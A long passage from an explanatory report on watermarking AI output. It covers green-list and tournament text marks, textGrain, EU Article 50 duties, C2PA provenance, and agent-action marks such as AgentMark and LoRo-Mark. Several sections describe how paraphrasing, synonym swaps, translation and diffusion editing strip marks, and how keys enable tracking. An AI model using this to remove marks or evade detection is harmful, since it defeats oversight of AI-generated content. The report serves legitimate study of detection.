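A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one at random. A text watermark alters that draw. In the green-list method, published in 2023, software uses the preceding token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then raises the model's scores for the green tokens by a fixed amount before the draw. The next position usually gets a different split, so the method doesn't favour any word permanently.

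If two words fit equally well but only one is on the green list, a boost that multiplies the odds of a green word by 1.5 raises that word's chance from 50% to 60%. Without needing the model, the detector uses the key to rebuild the lists for every position in the text and counts the green tokens.

The z-score states how far that count lies above the number expected by chance, measured in standard deviations. If a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green, and *g* of a passage's *n* tokens are green, then

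$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If each green list holds half the vocabulary and 60% of a passage's tokens are green, a 200-token passage has 120 green tokens, where chance would give 100. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so *z* is 2.8. A 400-token passage has 240 green tokens, where chance would give 200. The standard deviation is 10, so *z* is 4.0. Unmarked text would score 2.8 or more about once in 430 passages, and 4.0 or more about once in 32,000. *z* grows with the square root of the length, so doubling *z* takes four times as much text.

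An operator who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% sets the z-score threshold at about 2.33. Scores also vary among watermarked passages, so some fall below the threshold. If the model picks green tokens 60% of the time on average, about 70% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages would exceed it. With a threshold of 4.0, only half of the 400-token passages would be detected, and detecting 95% would require passages of about 790 tokens.

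These figures treat every token as an independent trial. A repeated phrase produces the same lists and the same chance matches each time, so a well-designed detector counts it only once.

### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

The green-list method changes the odds of each word, which slightly changes what the model writes. Google's SynthID-Text, in the setting that vendors report using, leaves the odds alone and changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game whose players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look random, but anyone who knows the digits can check whether a game used them.

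Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, describes the process with eight candidate words:

1. The software combines the most recent text with the secret key to produce a number called a seed.
2. It draws eight candidates from the model's normal probabilities, so a very likely word may appear several times.
3. It pairs the candidates off. The seed determines a score for each, the higher score wins, and a random choice settles ties.
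4. After three rounds one candidate remains. It becomes the next token, and the process starts again with a new seed.

The detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. A single round shows where the signal comes from. Suppose each word's score is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the two candidates are different words, at least one of them scores 1 three-quarters of the time, so the winner's average score is 0.75. If both draws produced the same word, the average is 0.5, as in unmarked text. When *c* is the chance that both draws produce the same word, the expected score is

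$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1-c}{4}$$

With two equally likely words, *c* is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.625.

This doesn't favour any word in the long run, because each candidate is equally likely to receive the higher score. However, Nemecek and colleagues explain that using one fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, and that developers reduce this effect by varying the seed.

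### Why code carries little signal

Both methods need the model to have more than one plausible next word. If one word has a probability of 99%, two draws will match 98% of the time, and the expected score in the one-round tournament falls to 0.505. Under the green-list method, if the only alternative is on the opposite list, the average share of green tokens would be 50.4% instead of 60%. A passage made up entirely of such choices would need about 236,000 tokens to reach a *z* of 4.

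Computer code and factual answers have many points where only one continuation is good, such as after "2 + 2 =". Anthropic doesn't apply Claude's watermark where the output has to be exact, so code generally carries less of it than prose. Comments within code can still carry the watermark because their wording is free.

Nemecek and colleagues tested watermark detection in code on 364 programming problems, using the open-source version of SynthID-Text with two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They report how often a watermarked sample scores higher than an unwatermarked one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 78% on Gemma and 82% on Llama for full-length prose, but only 55% and 57% for code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, and most of the rest were short.

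Many Claude users complained in August 2026 that a watermark would damage their code. In this experiment, 61.8% of Gemma's watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of its unmarked ones. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, a small but real loss. The larger problem for code is that the watermark is nearly undetectable. The effect on prose was no larger than that of rerunning the model with a different random seed. Google likewise found no difference in user ratings across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, though nobody outside the company has checked that result.

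### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. It lets the developer set a budget for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. If the possible tokens have probabilities *pᵢ*, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit, while a choice at 99 to 1 has only 0.08 bits. The developer sets the fraction of the entropy that the key may use. If that fraction were 30%, for example, the key could use 0.3 bits of the first choice but only 0.024 bits of the second. The rest stays random, so the model can still answer the same question in different ways. In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Desmarais quotes Xiang Li, a co-author of the textGrain technical report, comparing entropy to money that a developer can spend.

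Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, work out what this design costs. Let *Δ* be the probability that the model's next token is not its favourite, and *ε* the share of positions that still carry the mark after editing. Broadly, as texts get longer and these quantities shrink, a detector can find textGrain's mark only if

$$n\,\varepsilon^2\Delta^2$$

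keeps growing with the length *n*. For an older scheme called Gumbel-max, it is enough that *nε²Δ* grows. Because *Δ* is less than 1, squaring it makes the condition harder to meet, especially in predictable text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to the way textGrain divides up its random numbers rather than to the decision to preserve variety, and they construct a toy scheme that preserves as much variety and remains detectable where textGrain is not.

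The theorem concerns very long texts and doesn't compare textGrain with SynthID-Text, so little can be inferred from it about a 400-token answer in ordinary prose. However, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also propose a different statistical test that uses the same token scores as OpenAI's and, in theory, misses fewer watermarks as texts get longer, so OpenAI might be able to improve its detector without changing the text its models write.

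### Two sets of detection figures

OpenAI reports that its detector found textGrain's mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (about 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. The passages were answers to psychology questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Such answers leave the model free to choose its words. Detection is significantly less reliable for mathematics and recipes, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*, and Business Today also lists translated text as a weak case.

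The rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured for open SynthID-Text are much lower, but the two tests had little in common:

| | textGrain | Open SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The developer | University researchers |
| Text | Answers to psychology questions | Answers to 500 open-ended prompts on many subjects |
| Detector | OpenAI's own | Simple average of token scores |
| False-positive target | 1% | 1% |
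| Detected at 200 tokens | About 80% | 39% |
| Detected at 400 tokens | About 95% | 56–59% |

Any of the differences could account for part of the gap. A model that is more certain of its next word leaves less room for a mark, whichever method its developer uses. Google also distributes a trained detector for SynthID-Text, which might have detected more marked text than the simple average did. A developer can usually make a mark easier to detect by giving the key more influence, but this somewhat reduces variety or quality. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same model and prompts, with the same false-positive rate and the same loss of variety or quality. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat SynthID-Text in the company's own tests. Outside researchers at Cornell University and the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia had only just received access when Desmarais spoke to them in November.

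Both sets of figures improve more slowly with length than the *z*-score formula predicts. If every passage carried an equally strong signal, a method that detects 80% at 200 tokens would detect about 98% at 400, and one that detects 39% would reach about 72%. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some passages contain so few free choices that they remain hard to detect at twice the length. A detector can therefore have a good average detection rate and still miss nearly all text of certain kinds.

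### What editing does to the mark

In a separate OpenAI test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

Small edits weaken detection so much because each token's score depends on the tokens before it. Suppose the key uses the three preceding tokens, although this is not known to be textGrain's setting. Changing one token then disrupts its own score and those of the next three tokens, so a position keeps its signal only if its token and the three before it are all original. If 10% of tokens are changed at random, 66% of positions (0.9⁴) keep their signal, and if 25% are changed, 32% do. In the green-list example, detection at 400 tokens would fall from 95% to about 61% with 10% of tokens changed and about 14% with 25% changed, much like OpenAI's results.

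A designer can make the mark harder to remove by using the same lists throughout a text, but this also makes the lists easier for outsiders to work out. Nemecek and colleagues cite evidence that paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakens the signal and that translation destroys it. They also cite a theoretical result that anyone who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality. Advertised removers may not work, however. One tool for removing Claude's mark collected more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week, before anyone had published evidence that it was effective.

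### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and sets separate duties for providers and deployers. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The law firm Paul Weiss notes an exemption for systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

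The law requires marking that is "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". It sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 refer providers to the "state of the art", which changes as methods improve.

Under the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June, signatories should generally use at least two layers for images, audio and video, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Logging output is optional, as is fingerprinting, in which a provider stores a compact record of each output to compare with later texts.

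The only figure the Code sets for text watermarks is a minimum text length of 200 tokens. By itself, this would allow a watermark with a detection rate of either 39% or 80% at that length. Texts under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would need no watermark, which excludes much everyday writing, such as a short letter from the payment agent to a customer.

Companies can comply without signing the Code, but signing is easier. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that signatories can rely on the Code's measures, while other companies must show that their own measures satisfy Article 50. About 190 organisations had signed by early September, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

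The Commission had technical reasons for not requiring a single method. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, reports that the Commission concluded no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), an expert study, describes a conflict between two of these requirements. A robust mark survives editing, so somebody can change what a text says without removing the mark. A digital signature exposes any change but is easily lost. If a customer changes the amount in a genuine refund letter from €50 to €5,000, the watermark will probably survive and seem to support the false figure.

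The same study finds that no technique can meet the interoperability requirement unless providers and regulators agree on how to meet it. Each company has its own method and key, so a detector for one company's text cannot recognise another's. A regulator could require a common way to submit a text to every detector without making the companies share their keys.

### How the companies responded

Google had a head start because its Gemini products already used SynthID-Text. Users can't turn off Anthropic's version of the method, which the company applies worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to Europe.

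OpenAI had built an earlier text watermark but did not release it. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* recounts that in 2024 a person familiar with the project told the *Wall Street Journal* that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". OpenAI's published objections were that people could get around the watermark, that even a low error rate would wrongly flag a lot of text at scale, and that it would disproportionately affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI writing help. All of these problems remain, and the main change is that the law now requires a mark.

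In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI uses textGrain only for users in the EU, but API customers anywhere can switch it on for certain models. OpenAI activated it in ChatGPT in November, a few weeks before the transition period for existing systems ended, according to a *Le Monde* report cited in Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*.

That period ended on 2 December, so the duty now also covers systems that were on the market before August. Some texts may still lack a mark, however. On the day of the deadline, Clubic reported that Anthropic was still preparing the watermark for its older models.

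National authorities will largely decide how strictly to apply the rule at first, and some arrangements look temporary. Sweden's telecoms regulator, PTS, has a mandate to check the marking only until the end of 2026. PTS then becomes part of a new agency whose instructions don't mention supervision under the AI Act, according to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026).

### Who can run the detector and who checks the keys

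Watermarks are of little use to people who can't check for them. The Code expects signatories to offer detection tools, generally free of charge, but the law firm PLMJ notes that the Code treats access to less reliable mechanisms separately and gives watermark detection in free-form text as an example. OpenAI limits access to its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic promised a detection API in August, but on 6 November Timewell (2026), a company blog, still described the detector as a private preview. Google's SynthID Detector is public, and Gameblog's *L'Europe impose mercredi deux règles aux IA comme ChatGPT et Claude* (2026) says it can recognise marks from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. The OpenAI marks can't include textGrain, which OpenAI checks with its own detector and key, but OpenAI does put SynthID marks in its images.

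Restricting access to a detector makes the mark harder to remove, because anyone with unlimited use could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. But restriction also prevents outsiders from measuring the detector's errors, and anyone who disputes a result must depend on the company that produced that result. Nemecek and colleagues suggest giving accredited parties access to scores as well as verdicts. They also point to two-key schemes, in which a public key lets anyone verify a mark but not forge one.

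They want vendors to publish matched outputs with and without the watermark, the watermark's strength, and any entropy threshold below which it switches off. Vendors could disclose all of this without revealing the key or waiting for anyone else. They also recommend independent audits and a shared test protocol, but these need institutions that don't yet exist.

An audit of the keys would establish how many there are, who holds them, how often the vendor replaces them and whether each customer has a separate one. The answers affect accuracy as well as privacy. If a vendor has used ten keys and checks a text against each at a 1% false-positive rate, an unmarked text has a 9.6% chance of matching at least one, assuming the errors are independent. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the vendor would have to lower the rate for each key to about 0.1%, and would then detect less of the marked text.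 The same problem arises if someone submits a text to ten companies' detectors. Someone who stole a key could also write text that carries the vendor's mark without using its model.

### Estimating volumes of AI text

Text watermarks are closest to ready for measuring how much marked text a large collection contains. A researcher can correct the total for known error rates, and a mistake about a single document harms nobody directly.

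The correction depends on accurate detection and false-positive rates. Suppose 20% of 10,000 documents carry a watermark. The researcher assumes a detection rate of 92%, but the writers have replaced a tenth of their words with synonyms, which lowers the true rate to 66%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags about 14% of the documents, and the formula gives an estimate of 14.3% instead of 20%. Sampling error would usually be less than one percentage point, so a larger sample wouldn't fix the underestimate.

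An approved researcher could check both rates. They could measure how often the detector raises false alarms by running it on documents of the same kind from before the watermark existed. For the detection rate, they could generate marked text through the API and ask people to edit it as they normally would.

Even a correct estimate covers only marked text, so it is a lower limit on the amount of AI text. It leaves out ChatGPT text from outside the EU, most output from openly available models, and much short writing. The measured share will also rise when Anthropic adds the mark to older Claude models, even if people use AI no more than before.

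### Tracing unedited mass output

Spammers and influence campaigns may post large amounts of machine-written text without editing it. Individual posts are often too short to test, but a platform can combine them. If 52% of the tokens are green, the expected *z* is only 0.4 for one 100-token post but 4.0 for 100 such posts combined. The platform needs other evidence that the posts belong together, such as a shared account. It also has to discount repeated phrases, since campaigns often reuse templates.

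This makes watermarks useful for finding careless operators and for supporting a decision to investigate a group of accounts. Determined operators can rewrite the text or use a model that doesn't watermark its output, so a negative result doesn't clear anybody. A positive result points to a vendor's model rather than a person. To link the posts to a person, the vendor would have to compare them with its logs, which the Code doesn't require it to keep.

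The main obstacle is limited access to detectors. A platform that can test for only one company's watermark will miss spammers who use other companies' models. It may then wrongly conclude that spammers prefer the one model it can detect.

### Accusing an individual

Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) reported after the deadline that students who submit a chatbot's work now run a much greater risk. Teachers currently can't run OpenAI's detector unless they are approved researchers. Even with wider access, the results wouldn't be good enough to support an accusation.

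One problem is that watermark detectors can flag human-written text by chance. If each essay has a 1% risk of a false flag and the errors are independent, a student who submits 20 essays has an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. Where few students use AI, many of the flags would be false. Brookings, a research institution, argued that even a 1% false-positive rate is probably too high for education.

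A stricter threshold would reduce chance matches for long essays, but it wouldn't prevent wrong accusations when the watermark is real. If a student writes an essay in Hungarian and has Claude translate it, the English text will carry a strong watermark because Claude chose every word, even though the argument and research are the student's own. It is less clear whether proofreading triggers detection. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that it may, whereas Anthropic later explained that light corrections often leave too little signal. No vendor has published how often edited human text sets off its detector, so nobody can say how strong the evidence is in such cases.

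The errors are also predictably unfair, because someone who copies a chatbot's answer and rewords it may escape, while a student who openly uses a permitted translation tool gets flagged. Anthropic states that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. OpenAI warns that a mark doesn't show how much human judgement or creativity went into a passage. At most, a positive result gives a teacher a reason to ask about drafts and sources, and the student's answers should carry more weight than the flag.

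In the earlier case of the disputed refund letter, a complete log of the letters the payment agent sent would show directly whether the agent wrote it and whether somebody had changed the amount.

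## Marking images, audio, video and agent actions

A company can check its own logs to see whether its agent wrote a letter, but not to find out how an image from outside was made. If a customer asks the payment agent for a refund and attaches a picture of a smashed delivery, the company wants to know whether the picture was taken by a camera or generated by an AI system. Signed provenance metadata, invisible watermarks and fingerprints can each provide some evidence.

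### How each method traces a file

Provenance metadata is information attached to a file about its origin and edits. The main standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a camera or image generator saves a picture, its software computes a hash, a short number that changes if the picture data change at all. The software puts the hash in a record called a manifest, along with details such as the device, the time and any edits, and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature against a list of trusted signers, recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the manifest.

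If both checks succeed, the picture has not changed since it was signed, but the details in the manifest may still be false. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker who takes a screen capture of an AI-generated picture, adds a claim that a camera took it, and signs it with a certificate stolen from someone's device.

Ordinary handling can also remove or break the metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the causes. A missing manifest is therefore of little use in judging whether the customer's picture is genuine, especially as most genuine photographs don't have one either.

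An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or the sound. It usually carries an identifier, which may link to a manifest stored elsewhere. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it is more likely than metadata to survive a screenshot or compression. A detected mark is evidence that a certain company's system produced or processed the picture, but detectors sometimes miss marks and sometimes report marks that aren't there. A forger who copies the pattern onto another picture can also cause a false attribution, because the detector will find a valid identifier that belongs to a different picture.

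Fingerprinting software computes a "soft" hash from a simplified version of a picture, so that similar pictures give the same hash, and looks for that hash in a database. Platforms use this method to find known child abuse images and copyrighted videos. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file, so nobody can strip the fingerprint out, and it usually survives format conversion and a small loss of quality. But fingerprinting can't identify a picture that nobody has registered, and a match shows only that two pictures are alike. A small edit may change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint.

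Unrelated pictures can also share a fingerprint, either by chance or because an attacker has adjusted the pixels. The risk of a chance match grows with the size of the database. If an unrelated picture has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any given entry, and the database has 100 million entries, about one unrelated picture in ten will match at least one entry. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches.

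### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues worked out what a verifier could conclude after checking a file for all three signals. The manifest check has three possible results: no manifest, a manifest whose hash matches the file, and a manifest whose hash does not. The watermark and fingerprint checks each have five, including a failure to get any answer. Of the 75 combinations, Young and colleagues list 60 as possible. They derived the list by reasoning about attacks and errors, not by measuring what happened to real files.

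| What the verifier finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A valid attached manifest with a matching hash | 16 | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | 4 | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, but the hash does not match | 10 | Low |
| A fingerprint match, with no watermark or one that leads to no stored manifest | 18 | Lowest |
| No fingerprint match, and no watermark that leads to a manifest | 12 | None |

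Only 20 of the 60 give high confidence, because Young and colleagues require a matching hash in a signed manifest and consider a watermark or fingerprint insufficient without one. High confidence means that the file is the one the signer signed and that the signer's claims are unchanged. The claims are reliable only if the signing took place somewhere secure, such as a well-run data centre.

Some combinations are far more common than others, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable result until C2PA is more widespread.

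The hash requirement also makes watermarks less useful than their durability suggests. If a platform deletes the manifest but doesn't change the image data, the watermark can lead the verifier to a stored copy of the manifest and restore high confidence. But if the platform also compresses the image, or somebody takes a screenshot, the hash no longer matches and the result is low confidence, even if the watermark is intact.

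Some of the ratings are debatable. In eight of the combinations rated low or lowest, the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. An exact match should mean the same thing however the verifier found the manifest, unless another check contradicts it. Counting all eight would raise the total from 20 to 28.

### What to show the public

Young and colleagues are particularly worried about reversal attacks, which make real media look fake or fake media look real. In one example, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the picture. A website that checks only the watermark might then label the whole picture as AI-generated, which would discredit a real event.

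Their remedy is to show viewers a thumbnail of the original picture and mark the area that changed. They recommend that public verification tools consider displaying only high-confidence results, or at least separate these clearly from weaker ones. Investigators could still see the weaker signals, which they know how to combine with other evidence. Showing the public only high-confidence results would prevent many misunderstandings, but public tools would then show no result for most of the compressed copies that people see.

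As signed media become more common, people may start to distrust anything unsigned. That would be unfair to someone who records a human rights abuse on an old phone. Signing can also endanger people who record abuses if the certificate identifies them. Microsoft has released an open-source prototype of techniques that hide the signer's identity while keeping the signature verifiable.

How much a valid signature proves also depends on the security of the signing device. The owner of an ordinary computer can alter the signing program or misuse its key, so a signature from that computer proves less than one from a data centre. Phones are somewhat safer because Android and iOS can detect some kinds of tampering. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets certificates reflect these differences, but there is still no agreed way to explain them to viewers.

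### Removing the marks

Watermarks survive ordinary handling much better than deliberate attempts to remove them. Young and colleagues cite two teams that removed watermarks almost perfectly with minimal loss of quality. One won a competition to remove invisible watermarks from images, and the other, O'Reilly and colleagues, worked on speech. Another study, from 2025, found that editing pictures with a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, can break watermarks designed to survive conventional distortions. Someone who asks an AI tool to tidy up a picture might therefore remove its watermark by accident.

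As with text, unlimited access to a detector would help attackers remove the mark. Young and colleagues want companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public. They expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat all three methods.

The European Commission paid for a study of audio by independent experts, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed more than a dozen specialists and circulated a questionnaire. They concluded that no single technology meets all four requirements of Article 50, as the Commission's experts on text also found. They judged that audio watermarks have problems with robustness and with compatibility between companies, and that fingerprints work only for recordings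 already known. They recommend combining signed metadata, watermarks and forensic analysis of unmarked recordings. They ran no new robustness tests, so their conclusion is a well-informed judgement without an error rate.

Forensic analysis also has weaknesses. Microsoft's researchers speculate that the company's in-house detectors are about 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators if nobody has tried to fool them. Young and colleagues cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult test sets. They also argue that mistakes by the best detectors may do the most damage, because people trust those detectors most.

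### Deployment on platforms

Companies already use these methods in popular products. OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to images in 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to images made with ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and in July it extended this to audio. Nvidia also uses SynthID.

OpenAI also runs a public tool that checks images and audio for both signals. If the tool finds neither, it reports no conclusion, which is the right policy because the marks are so easily lost. It also reports a watermark when there is no metadata, a result that Young and colleagues would treat as low confidence. The two approaches differ partly because they address different questions. A surviving watermark may be good evidence that OpenAI's system handled a picture, but it can't show that the picture is unchanged. In its announcement, OpenAI gives no error rates and doesn't explain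 how it prevents people from using the tool to get better at removing the mark.

Once a file leaves the company that made it, the signals of its origin depend on the platforms that carry it. Young and colleagues posted a picture with C2PA metadata on several services in February 2026. LinkedIn displayed the C2PA icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader had declared the use of AI, so a dishonest uploader could avoid the label by not declaring it. The test used only one picture, but it shows that a correctly signed file may reach viewers without any indication of its origin.

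California will require large platforms to detect, keep and display certain provenance data from January 2027. Young and colleagues warn that the rule might also cover unsigned camera metadata, which anyone can edit, for example to pass off an old disaster as a new one. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, has made no binding commitment to follow its researchers' recommendations, according to The Decoder's article *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

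In the refund case, a valid manifest from a secure camera would be good evidence that the customer's picture is a real photograph, but not that it shows this delivery. A watermark would justify asking for another picture. The company shouldn't hold a missing manifest or watermark against the customer.

### Marking what an agent does

A text or image watermark can't mark a payment, which is little more than an amount, an account and a date. Researchers have therefore tried to hide a mark in an agent's choice of actions. *Agent Guide* (2025) proposed an early version that makes an agent more likely to pick certain actions, much as the green-list method favours certain words. These small distortions can add up over a long task. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind on simulated household tasks, and the agent's success rate fell from 89.5% to 78.8%.

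AgentMark, their own method, is designed to leave the odds unchanged. At each step the agent lists its options and gives each a probability. The software sorts the probabilities from highest to lowest, *p*₁ to *pₙ*, and forms groups. Group *k* contains the top *k* options, and the software uses it with probability

$$q_k = k\,(p_k - p_{k+1})$$

where the probability after the last one counts as zero. Suppose the payment agent gives 50% to checking the supplier's record, 30% to reopening the invoice and 20% to asking a clerk. The group with one option gets a probability of 0.2, the group with two gets 0.2, and the group with all three gets 0.6. A secret key determines which group the software uses, and the next bits of a hidden identifier determine the option within it. Since each option in a group is equally likely, the overall chance of checking the record is 0.2 + 0.2/2 + 0.6/3, which is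 still 50%.

Someone with the key can reverse the process and read the identifier. A group of one option carries no information, a group of two carries one bit, and a group of three about 1.5 bits, so this step carries about 1.1 bits on average. A step carries almost no information when the agent is nearly certain of its choice.

On ToolBench, a set of tasks that require software tools, AgentMark embedded an average of 4.93 bits per task, enough to distinguish about 30 agents. Distinguishing a million would take 20 bits, and the verifier also needs spare bits to rule out chance matches. Each spare bit halves the false-positive rate, so eight reduce it to about 0.4%. At ToolBench's rate, embedding all 28 bits would take about six tasks, so one disputed payment would carry far too few bits to identify the agent.

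Huang and colleagues' AgentMark spreads the identifier across the agent's steps so that the verifier can recover it even if part of the log is missing. But the verifier needs an accurate record of what the agent saw at each remaining step. When the researchers reworded these observations without changing their meaning, the verifier recovered the right bits at only 17% of steps. An operator with a log complete enough for AgentMark usually already knows which agent produced it, so the mark would be useful mainly if someone had copied the agent or removed its name from the log.

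The effect on performance is also in dispute. Huang and colleagues found almost no change on ToolBench, where the success rate was 59.7% with the mark and 59.9% without it. *LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentMark on 300 other tasks, and the marked agent met the request in 165 of them, compared with 193 for the unmarked agent. Zou and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a small model, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. It may arise because AgentMark preserves only the probabilities that the agent lists, which may not match how the agent would otherwise have behaved.

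### LoRo-Mark's hidden test

LoRo-Mark addresses the narrower problem of a company reselling somebody else's agent under its own name. The owner sends the suspected service a normal-looking request with a secret code hidden in details such as a budget or a date. Software around the model checks for the code before the model runs. If the code is valid, the agent performs a sequence of actions that encodes the owner's message. If there is no code, the agent works exactly as it would without LoRo-Mark.

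Zou and colleagues tried 10,000 ordinary tasks, and none triggered the special sequence. By the rule of three, this supports a false-activation rate below 0.03%. The cryptography gives a stronger reason for confidence, because an ordinary request would have about a one-in-four-billion chance of containing a valid 32-bit code. On the same 300 tasks, the agent scored exactly the same with LoRo-Mark as without it.

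In the default setting, the agent spells out a 104-bit message three times. With 64 possible actions at each step, every action carries six bits, so the sequence takes 52 steps. To recover the message, the owner takes a majority vote among the copies. Zou and colleagues replaced some of the actions at random, as a reseller might, and measured how often the owner could still read the whole message:

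| Copies of the message | Steps | 10% of actions replaced | 20% replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 | 88% | 34% | 5% |
| 5 | 87 | 99% | 74% | 27% |
| 7 | 122 | 100% | 91% | 59% |

The owner could also recover the message from the first 18 of the 52 steps, which contain one full copy. But the owner could not decode it if a reseller displayed only the final answer.

LoRo-Mark can't show which agent sent a particular payment, because it marks actions only during the owner's tests. Using it on a payment agent might be dangerous, since during a test the hidden message determines the agent's actions, whatever the task requires. The developer would have to exclude any action that moves money. An auditor might also reasonably object to software that changes an agent's behaviour when it receives a secret signal, which anyone who stole the keys could send.

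### Watermarks as a monitoring tool

A mark that identifies an agent or a user can also be used to track them. In *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) argue that watermarks already give some people the power to monitor others, and that this power needs testing and rules. They do not recommend watermarks for catching misbehaving AI, although the title might suggest that.

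Researchers gave 16 simulated accounts separate keys and tested nine text watermarks and three image watermarks. Although none of the marks contained an account name, an observer with all the keys could attribute at least 96% of outputs to the right account by trying each key.

A large service has far more than sixteen accounts. With a million accounts and a false-positive rate of one in a million for each key, a text would still match one wrong account on average. If 60% of tokens are green under the green-list method, only about half of 560-token texts would reach even the threshold for that rate. Tracing individuals across a large service would therefore require long texts or several texts known to come from the same person.

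Outsiders without the keys could also learn to tell which account produced a watermarked text or image. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on texts labelled by account and watermarked with a green-list method. With 4,000 texts per account, it identified the source of 73% of new texts, compared with 6% expected from guessing. Accuracy reached 91% for one image watermark. Accuracy fell to near chance when there was no watermark or all the accounts shared a key, so the classifier must have been recognising the watermarks.

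This could expose an employee who publishes under her own name with an AI system's help and later uses the same account to write an anonymous complaint. The danger is limited for now, because few people publish thousands of such texts, and with 100 texts per account the classifier was right only 11% of the time. Aremu and colleagues also trained a classifier to find one particular account. It recognised all 100 of that account's texts but wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others. If the employee had written one in every 1,000 texts searched, only about 3% of the flags would be correct.

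AI companies can already trace their users through logs, but Aremu and colleagues argue that watermarks add a new risk because they travel with the text and work for anyone who has the keys, while logs stay with the company. An authority that received the keys for one investigation could go on using them. Keys shared among users would protect them better, but would also prevent the company from tracing a fraudster. Changing the keys regularly would limit long-term tracking, unless the observer had a record linking old keys to new ones.

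Aremu and colleagues tested text and images, not agents' actions, but a permanent identifier in an agent's choices would raise the same concern, because anyone with the key and the logs could link everything the agent had done for its user. The mark would show who acted but not whether the action was harmful, so the operator would still need an ordinary monitor.

Agent watermarks are much further from practical use than media marks. Huang and colleagues tested AgentMark in simulated homes and social networks and on ToolBench, and Zou and colleagues used tasks from a public dataset. Neither team reports a trial in a live product. Both methods are probably at about level 4 on NASA's scale, the laboratory stage. A company that needs to prove which agent sent a payment could instead give each agent its own key and have separate software sign every log entry, much as a C2PA camera signs a photograph.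 That would identify the agent from a single payment without altering its decisions.

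## Timetables and research funding against the pace of agent deployment

Turning a laboratory method such as AgentMark into a product takes time, and agents change in the meantime. One measure of that change is the length of the tasks agents can complete, which METR tracks mainly for software work and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks for cyberattacks.

### How fast task length is growing

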